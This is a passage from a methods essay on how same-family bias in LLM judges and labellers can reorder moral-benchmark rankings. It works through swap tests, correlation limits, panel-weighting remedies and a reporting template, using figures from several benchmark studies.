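GPT-5 leads Gemini-2.5-Pro by 0.061 on GPT-made items and by 0.035 on Gemini-made ones. In the notation of the reversal rule, *d* + *a* = 0.061 and *d* − *b* = 0.035, so the two families' advantages add up to 0.026. GPT-5's lead is about 43% smaller on the Gemini-made items, even though the correlation is nearly perfect.

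It would be easy to conclude that GPT-4o's scenarios had flattered GPT-5, but the unrelated models suggest otherwise. Qwen, InternVL3 and GLM fell by 0.041 on average, almost exactly as much as GPT-5. The Gemini-made items seem to be harder for strong models in general, and GPT-5 lost no more than an unrelated model would. Gemini-2.5-Pro is the exception, since it lost 0.025 less than the unrelated average. If there is any favouritism here, it is in the replacement items, which Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote, and not in the original ones. (The five weaker models changed by 0 to 0.020, but several of them score close to chance and have little to lose, so they make a poor comparison.)

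The difference is clearest in the judgement task, where Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy rose from 0.695 to 0.711 on Gemini-made items, while the accuracy of the other four models in the table fell by 0.016 to 0.038.

This is still weak evidence of a Gemini advantage. The three unrelated models fell by 0.024 to 0.056, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's fall was only 0.008 smaller than Qwen's. Yan and colleagues give no intervals. If the second version has as many items as the first and the answers are independent, the 95% interval on the shift of 0.026 runs from about 0 to 0.05. The true interval could be narrower, because both models answered the same items, or wider, because all the scenarios are based on only 116 vignettes.

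Swapping the generator also changed the wording. Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote new scenes and dialogue, and Yan and colleagues suggest that the background information in the dialogue affects how hard an item is. Gemini-2.5-Pro might do better on that style of dialogue for reasons unrelated to its moral judgement. Having a third model reword both sets of scenarios would help separate the two explanations. The foundation labels came from the same vignettes both times, so the swap provides very little evidence about what would happen if a different model supplied the labels.

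Second place is the most doubtful position in the ranking. GPT-4o led Gemini-2.5-Pro by 0.016 on scenarios GPT-4o had written itself, but it was not among the ten models in the second test. If its score had fallen by 0.041, as the average unrelated model's did, it would have dropped to 0.685, below Gemini-2.5-Pro's 0.694. A drop only as large as Qwen's would have kept it ahead at 0.702.

### What a high correlation leaves open

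The ten models in the swap scored between 0.433 and 0.771 on the original items. A correlation across such a wide range mostly shows that good models beat poor ones on both versions. If GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro had exchanged their scores on the Gemini-made items, so that Gemini came first, the correlation would still have been 0.975.

A correlation *r* can be converted into something more useful for judging a lead. If a straight line predicts the new scores from the old ones, the typical prediction error is

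(standard deviation of the new scores) × √(1 − *r*²).

Here a model's typical error is 0.113 × √(1 − 0.992²), or about 0.014. Two models' errors would typically differ by √2 times as much, about 0.020. That is much smaller than the 0.061 gap between first and second place in the swap, but larger than the 0.011 gap between second and third. Adding several very weak models would raise the correlation without making the order at the top any more certain.

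Rank correlations have the same weakness. If two neighbours change places among *n* models, Spearman's rank correlation falls only to

1 − 12 / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

which is 0.988 for ten models and 0.998 for twenty. The formula is the same whether the models that changed places are first and second or ninth and tenth. When *ReFigBench* swapped its judge and reported a rank correlation of 0.988 over ten agent configurations, exactly one neighbouring pair had changed places.

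A large family advantage can also leave most of a ranking unchanged, because it raises the scores of all the models in the family together. If three of ten models belong to the labeller's family and get the same advantage, the three keep their order among themselves, and so do the other seven. Only 21 of the 45 pairs can reverse, because only those pair a model from the family with one outside it.

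This may help explain the results of *GAUGE* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks for simulated users. A Claude Opus 4.8 judge scored agents higher than a GPT-5.5 judge did, and on a seven-point scale the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for the others. The two judges' rankings still had a correlation of 0.92, and *GAUGE* concludes that same-family preference affects the absolute scores but not the validity of the ranking. That is reasonable for the ranking as a whole, but the choice of judge could still decide which of two agents ranks higher when a Claude agent and a GPT agent are less than 0.75 points apart. Rankings from repeat runs of the GPT judge had an average agreement of only 0.74, so some pairs would change places even with the same judge.

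### Reversals without a family advantage

When a model ranks higher under a judge from its own family, the shared family may not be the reason. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The comparisons involved nine systems from 2025 and covered general requests, not moral ones. Han and Kim fixed their analysis and hypotheses in advance, and predicted then that rankings would stay stable when the judge changed.

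None of the judges' rankings fully matched the voters' ranking. Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking and the voters' ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 means that two rankings agree on every pair and 0 means that they agree on half. The voters put Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while the judges Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both put it fourth.

On its own, this looks like a textbook family advantage. Han and Kim also measured how much more each judge favoured each company's systems than the voters did, which makes it possible to compare the Anthropic judges with the others:

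| Judge | Extra support for Anthropic's systems |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 points |

The judge that favoured Anthropic's systems most was from OpenAI, and one of the three Anthropic judges marked them down. On average, the Anthropic judges gave them about 2 extra points and the outside judges about 7. So Claude Opus 4's rise may have more to do with the kind of answer Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 score highly than with their belonging to the same family. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its unusual results, so its figure isn't a reliable baseline. If Flash-Lite were the only outside judge, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 would again seem to favour their family strongly.

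Position bias can also reorder models. Awuni and colleagues report that panel composition changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes (95% interval 16.4% to 20.8%), where each outcome is the result of comparing two answers to one prompt. They compared a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates against a reference panel with one judge from each of the four families. These changes can go in both directions and cancel out, so the figure does not mean that 18.5% of leaderboard places would change.

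Favouritism explains only part of the disagreement between panels. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family. A panel made up only of Gemma judges disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of outcomes, compared with 22.1% for a panel of Qwen judges. Gemma chose a different winner on 78.8% of pairs when the two answers changed places. A judge that ignored the answers' content would produce that figure if it chose the first answer about 88% of the time. A builder who saw only the 58.3% might attribute it to family preference, when it mostly reflects a preference for the first answer shown.

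### Leads smaller than the advantage

A small advantage can change a ranking when the best models score almost the same. In *Play Favorites*, most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, on question answering and summarisation tasks with no moral content. *Play Favorites* notes that a gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would be about as large as the self-preference it measured. By the reversal rule, if one of the two models is the judge, a lead of that size can't establish which is better. The paper does not show a reversal between them.

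The study does show that a judge's bias can affect the order of pairs that don't include the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the scores of both older Claude models in the study, so either could rank above a slightly better Llama or Mistral model. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, gave its own outputs lower scores, mainly on faithfulness to the source text, and a judge like that could lower its own model's rank.

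Self-preference also varied with the task. Most models showed more of it on open-ended questions than on summaries. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more of it when judging factual correctness than when judging most other qualities. An advantage measured on one kind of item therefore can't safely be compared with a lead on another. A builder who wants to test a moral ranking should measure the advantage on the items used in that ranking.

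Awuni and colleagues similarly compare their average lift of 6.7 points with the gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a general chat leaderboard. The lift is larger than eight of the nine gaps, and the median gap was 1.09 points. They don't claim that the leaderboard is wrong, since its win rates and their lift are different quantities. But a much weaker preference than the one they found could change the order of models separated by such small gaps.

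The top scores on MM-MoralBench are also close. The gaps between adjacent models in the top five are 4.5, 1.6, 1.1 and 2.7 points, all within the working range for a family advantage on fixed labels.

A regression may detect an advantage that is hard to see in a ranking. In CAREBench, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues recalculated every model's failure rate under each judge alone. They saw no strong family pattern except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge, even though models had 30% lower odds of an "unacceptable" verdict when they judged themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the least stable judge and the furthest from the human annotations. The researchers looked for judges that failed their own family less often than other families. This row contrast could miss a judge's favouritism if the candidate from its own family was weak.

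### Testing the top of a ranking

To find out which places in a moral ranking depend on the labeller, a builder can compare the models in pairs, starting from the top:

1. Calculate the gap between the two models under every available labeller, and resample the items to get an interval for each gap.
2. Make sure that one of the labellers belongs to the family of the model that is behind. Its labels are the hardest test for the leader.
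3. If no such labeller is available, compare the published lead with the thresholds in the first table of this section. Use the advantage measured on the same items, or five points for each family if nobody has measured it.
4. If the order reverses, run the control swap between two unrelated labellers before attributing the reversal to a family advantage.
5. Report the orders that hold under every labeller, and treat the remaining pairs as unresolved.

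An order that holds under every labeller can still be wrong. In Han and Kim's study, 23 pairs of systems had a clear human winner. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of them and got the same one wrong, so comparing the two judges would not have revealed the error. Requiring agreement was more useful when one of the judges was poor. Luna reached a conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on only seven, but Luna and Haiku agreed on eight pairs and were right on seven of them. Requiring them to agree left the other 15 pairs without a conclusion.

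The same test applies to scenario writers. In MM-MoralBench, GPT-5 scores higher than Gemini-2.5-Pro with either writer, and even its smaller lead, 3.5 points, exceeds the sampling error of about two points. GPT-5 also beat GPT-4o by 4.5 points on scenarios that GPT-4o wrote. Qwen2.5-VL-32B trails GPT-5 by at least 5.4 points on both versions, so scenarios written by a Qwen model would have to favour it by more than that to put it first. GPT-5's first place therefore looks secure. The order of GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-32B is unresolved because they are within 2.7 points of one another on the original items, and nobody has tested GPT-4o on the second version or any of the three on scenarios written by a Qwen model.

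## Scoring and reporting when every labeller has relatives

Most moral benchmarks test models from all the large developers, so any capable labeller is likely to have a relative among the candidates. The builder still has to publish scores. Remedies differ in which parts of the same-family advantage they remove, and the easiest ones remove the least.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost |
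|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller from a family with no candidates | Advantage through a shared family | Links through training on the labeller's output | Models from that family can't be ranked |
| No model judges itself | Self-repetition and self-preference | Any advantage for siblings | Almost nothing |
| No model is scored by its own family | The whole family advantage | Differences in strictness, unless corrected | Fewer labels per candidate |
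| Average over one labeller per family | Most of the distortion, if the advantages are similar | Unequal advantages and biases that all families share | One labelling run per family |
| Expert check of the judge on each candidate | Nothing directly, but it can expose an unsuitable judge | Favouritism that the accuracy measure misses | Expert grading of a sample |
| Human labels on disputed items | The labellers' influence on those items | Annotators' errors, and errors that all labellers share | Several people per disputed item |

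### A labeller with no relatives in the test

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, GPT-4o judged 17 candidate models, none of them from OpenAI. They were Centaur (a model trained on data from psychology experiments), four Gemmas, three Llamas, two Mistrals, five Qwens and two Geminis.

This suited the study, which tested whether questionnaire scores predict a model's behaviour and didn't need a GPT candidate. A public leaderboard would have to leave out every GPT model or find another grader for them. A second grader brings back the problem of strictness, because different graders would score the GPT models and the other models.

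Candidates from other companies may still have been trained on GPT-4o's answers, and developers don't always disclose their training data. A builder should therefore also check how similar each candidate is to the labeller.

### Barring a model from judging itself

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) excluded only self-judging. Twenty models estimated how acceptable people in different countries find behaviour such as abortion, and wrote out their reasoning. Each model then marked the other 19 models' reasoning as valid or invalid without knowing which model had written it.

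Six of the 20 models are from OpenAI, so five of the 19 judges of any OpenAI model are its relatives. Phi-3, the only Microsoft model, has no relatives on its panel. If judges approved their relatives' reasoning six percentage points more often than they otherwise would, an OpenAI model would gain 6 × 5/19, or about 1.6 points, and Phi-3 would gain nothing.

An advantage of that size would not explain GPT-4's lead at the top of the table. Judges approved 91.7% of GPT-4's reasoning and 89.4% of Gemini-Pro's. Gemini-Pro also has two relatives among its judges, both from Google, so if the family advantage were the same for both models, it would have to be about 15 points to account for the gap. Two other OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-3.5-turbo, got only about 73%.

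Mohammadi and colleagues also limited the harm by using these verdicts only for quality control. The main scores compare the models' estimates with two international surveys. Models with more peer approval tended to agree more with the World Values Survey, with a correlation of 0.74. For the Pew survey, the correlation was only 0.39 and not statistically significant. A ranking by peer approval would have put GPT-4o first, but Claude-3-Opus matched the World Values Survey best.

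A ban on self-judging removes more of the bias for some judges than for others. Pombal and colleagues compared twelve judges' scores on medical conversations with a majority vote of five models, after removing each judge's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B scored its own answers 10.9 points too high and those of its two larger siblings 8.5 and 5.8 points too high, so a ban would have left most of the bias in place. GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points too high but those of its sibling GPT-OSS-120B 1.5 points too low. On programming tasks, however, GPT-5 wrongly passed its sibling's failures about 12 times as often as those of unrelated models. A builder therefore can't rely on results from one task to predict whether a judge will favour its siblings on another.

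### Dropping relatives or averaging over families

Scoring each candidate only with labellers from other families seems like the obvious solution. In the invented table of three families, candidate A would lead B by four points and B would lead C by four if nobody had an advantage. Leaving out the diagonal gives these averages:

- Candidate A: (0.80 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.81
- Candidate B: (0.80 + 0.78) / 2 = 0.79
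- Candidate C: (0.76 + 0.72) / 2 = 0.74

With the family advantage gone, A now leads B by only two points, and B leads C by five. But each candidate was scored by a different pair of labellers. Candidate A was scored by the strict labeller B and not by the generous labeller A, and the reverse is true of candidate B.

The scores from unrelated pairs are enough to correct this. Labellers A and B scored candidate C at 0.76 and 0.72, so A is four points more generous than B. Labellers B and C scored candidate A at 0.80 and 0.82, so C is two points more generous than B. Compared with the average labeller, A is therefore two points generous, B is two points strict and C is neutral. Candidate A's unrelated labellers were one point strict on average, and candidate B's were one point generous. Adjusting for this gives candidates A, B and C scores of 0.82, 0.78 and 0.74, which restores both four-point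 gaps. The fixed-effects regression makes the same adjustment when the table is less tidy.

Keeping every cell and averaging over all three labellers is simpler and gives scores of 0.84, 0.80 and 0.76. The gaps between them are right, but each score is two points too high because each candidate gets a six-point advantage from one of the three labellers.

They are right only because the three advantages are equal. If only family A had an advantage, of 12 points, averaging would add four points to A's score and none to the others, doubling A's lead over B. Similarly, if three labellers each gave their own family a six-point advantage, a candidate with no labeller from its family would start two points behind the others.

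More generally, if the labellers from a candidate's family carry a share *w* of the total weight and its advantage is *a*, averaging leaves *wa* in its score. The gap between candidates A and B is wrong by

*w*_A *a*_A − *w*_B *a*_B.

On a panel of four, two GPT labellers would give GPT candidates half the same-family advantage they would get from an all-GPT panel, while one Claude labeller would give Claude candidates a quarter of theirs. A panel should have one labeller per family or give each family the same total weight.

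### A panel with unequal weights

In CAREBench, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues calculated the risk score for each reply as a weighted average of scores from Claude Opus 4.6 (70%), GPT-5.4 (25%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (5%). They chose these weights, and the threshold for an unacceptable reply, so that the results would match human annotations as closely as possible.

By the formula above, Claude candidates keep 70% of any advantage from the Claude judge, at least before the threshold turns scores into verdicts. Claude models also took the top two places, with Claude Fable 5 failing on 2.3% of prompts and Claude Opus 4.6 on 7.0%. GPT-5.5 came third at 21.7%. A reader who saw only the weights and the ranking would have good reason to be suspicious.

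Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tested this by regrading the replies with equal weights, with two panels that excluded Opus, and with each judge alone. Opus 4.6 still had a relatively low failure rate and GPT-5.4 a relatively high one under every set of weights, including those without Opus. Of the single judges, only Gemini changed the comparisons much. The heavy weight on Opus therefore doesn't explain the large differences between models.

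Equal weights would have lowered the panel's kappa with the human annotations from 0.55 to 0.50. For comparison, two parents rating the same replies had a kappa of 0.52. Accepting a kappa 0.05 lower seems reasonable if it prevents any one model family from controlling most of the score, particularly since the builder can publish both versions.

The middle of the ranking is less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 failed on 31.9%, 33.1% and 33.6% of prompts. The regression that adjusts for same-family leniency leaves them in that order, but they are effectively tied, because their coefficients are 0.92, 0.95 and 1.03, with standard errors of about 0.11 each, calculated from the published p-values.

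### What a majority vote achieves

Averaging gives each candidate partial credit on a disputed item, while a majority vote produces a single label. When three labellers split two to one on a yes-or-no item, a candidate that agrees with the majority gets 2/3 of a point under averaging, and one that agrees with the minority gets 1/3. Under a majority vote they get 1 and 0, so split items add three times as much to the gap between them. A labeller's sibling gains when that labeller casts the deciding vote and loses when the others outvote it.

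Pombal and colleagues tested majority votes by five judges from different families on the tasks that a program could check. The table gives the ratio of the wrong-pass rate on a panel member's own code to the rate on unrelated models' code, where 1 means equal treatment.

| Model | Share of code tests passed | Ratio when judging alone | Ratio under the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 20.15 | 4.18 |
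| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 83% | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69% | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 1.34 | 0.48 |

The vote significantly reduced the ratio for every model except Qwen. GPT-5's ratio fell by almost four fifths but was still above 4. Its starting ratio looks extreme partly because GPT-5 rarely passed failed tests in other models' code. It wrongly passed an average of 1.9% of them in unrelated models' code, compared with 38% in its own.

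What remains may mostly reflect differences in how hard the models' mistakes are to judge. If the committee simply favoured its members, all five ratios should be above 1. Instead, they roughly follow each model's coding ability, and Pombal and colleagues found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to judge. The committee could be missing GPT-5's mistakes because they are subtle.

On a second benchmark, made up of instructions such as "no commas", the committee reduced GPT-5's ratio from 1.47 to 1.10 and Qwen's from 1.30 to 1.19, but none of the individual reductions was statistically significant.

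Voting also can't remove mistakes that the judges share. On requirements that every model had failed, the correct verdict was always "not met", so any agreement beyond chance had to come from judges making the same errors. That agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.31 for instructions and 0.15 for code. Machidon's frontier models tended to disagree with the human majority on the same moral items, so a committee of them would often outvote the one that agreed with people.

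### Checking the judge on each candidate

A builder can also choose a single judge by its worst result against human graders, as *MoReBench* does. Two experts graded three models' responses to 100 of its scenarios. They agreed well (kappa 0.75), and the researchers randomly chose one of them as the reference for 7,176 decisions. Each judge's score was the lowest of five F1 scores, one for each of the three models and one for each of the two scenario types.

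GPT-5 was the best judge, with an F1 of 77.46, but grading with it cost $156. The researchers chose GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 76.29 for $1.91, so an OpenAI judge grades OpenAI candidates. Llama 4 Maverick scored 75.03 for $1.70, so avoiding OpenAI would have lowered F1 by about 1.3 points at no extra cost. All twelve judges in the published selection scored between 73.69 and 77.46, which suggests that builders can often choose a judge for its independence with little loss in F1.

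The lowest F1 is a good safeguard against a judge that misreads one model's answers. It can still miss favouritism, because F1 doesn't show which way the errors go. Suppose a relative and an unrelated model each meet 500 of 1,000 criteria, and the judge makes 150 mistakes on each:

| Candidate | Criteria wrongly passed | Criteria wrongly failed | Macro-F1 | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
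| Relative | 100 | 50 | 0.85 | 55% |
| Unrelated | 50 | 100 | 0.85 | 45% |

The two models are equally good and the judge is equally accurate on both, but the one related to the judge wins by ten points. Builders who have paid for expert grades should also publish wrong passes minus wrong failures for each candidate. With about 2,400 decisions per model, as in *MoReBench*, and errors on a fifth of them, the 95% interval for this difference would be roughly two points either way. The true interval would be somewhat wider because the decisions about one response aren't independent.

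### Remedies that did little

Hiding authors' names from the labeller is a common precaution, but in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, self-preference was slightly stronger, by about 8%, when the names were hidden. The paper concludes that hiding identity addresses very little of the bias, even though the bias increased in this comparison. Benchmark builders should still hide the names, because names changed verdicts substantially in other experiments, but they can't rely on this to control for family advantage.

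Giving judges grading criteria made little difference to the bias. When the same judges ranked answers to 100 questions without the five criteria, the bias was 1.26 positions, compared with 1.22 in the main study. This test is limited because the instructions let judges rank answers in a different order from their own rubric scores. The code results of Pombal and colleagues are stronger evidence, because GPT-5 still favoured its own work even though a program could check every requirement.

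The format of the judgement matters more than the wording of the criteria. Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers side by side than when they checked requirements or gave a score. Wording may have a small effect. On medical conversations, the odds of a self-favouring mistake were about 8% higher for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe a merit. Self-preference also seemed stronger on communication and emergency referrals, which are closer to moral advice than medical facts are.

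When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned more on the instruction benchmark, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, while its self-preference ratio went from 0.98 to about 1.6. The intervals are wide, so reasoning may not have made the bias worse, but there is no sign that it reduced the bias.

Removing criteria that judges disagree on reduced self-preference in the same benchmark. Doing this with moral items would defeat the purpose, because it would remove the contested questions where the choice of labeller matters.

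### When people have to decide

Model labels can show whether a ranking depends on the labeller, but not which labeller is closer to human judgement. If a GPT candidate leads under GPT labels, a Claude candidate leads under Claude labels and outside labellers are split, adding more model labellers won't settle the question. It also won't help when a candidate from the labeller's own family shows extra agreement that might come from real skill. In both cases, only human labels on the disputed items can decide between the labellers.

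With 90 disputed items, the share on which people side with one labeller has a 95% interval of about ten points either way, which is narrow enough to detect a clear preference but not a slight one. One annotator per item is too few, because the two parents in the CAREBench check agreed on only 78% of replies.

Sometimes people will be split as well. Treating a 52% majority as the right answer would then make part of the ranking almost random. The builder can instead give each answer credit equal to the share of people who chose it, or report those items separately.

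*MoReBench* takes a third option and scores the reasoning without treating either verdict as correct. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for one conclusion and another group wrote it for the opposite conclusion. The two sets of reasoning scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, with no significant difference. This method still needs people to write the criteria and a judge to apply them.

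### A reporting template

Estimates of the advantage should use the benchmark's own items and the same units as its scores. In the medical study, self-preference was only about half as large in simulated consultations as on single questions. The choice of measure can also change the sign of the estimate. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers higher than other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, because raw scores also reflect how strict a judge is.

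Any consensus used as a reference should exclude the family being tested. When Pombal and colleagues removed each judge's family from their medical reference, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 1.00, which looks fair, to 1.26.

The last column fills in the template for MM-MoralBench from its published results.

| Field | What to report | MM-MoralBench |
|---|---|---|
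| Labeller and version | Exact model, date and prompt, and the same for any scenario writer or judge | GPT-4o wrote the scenarios and the lines that fix most labels; psychologists' vignettes fix the moral foundations |
| Relatives among the candidates | The labeller itself, its siblings and any model known to have learned from its output | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
| Disagreement between labellers | Share of items on which a blind labeller from another family differs, and how often the original labeller changes its own answer | Not measured |
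| Estimated advantage | Points with a 95% interval, separately for the labeller and its siblings | 2.6 points for the GPT and Gemini families combined (roughly 0 to 5), from changing the scenario writer |
| Orders that survive | Pairs with the same order under every labeller, and pairs that remain unresolved | GPT-5 first; GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-32B unresolved |
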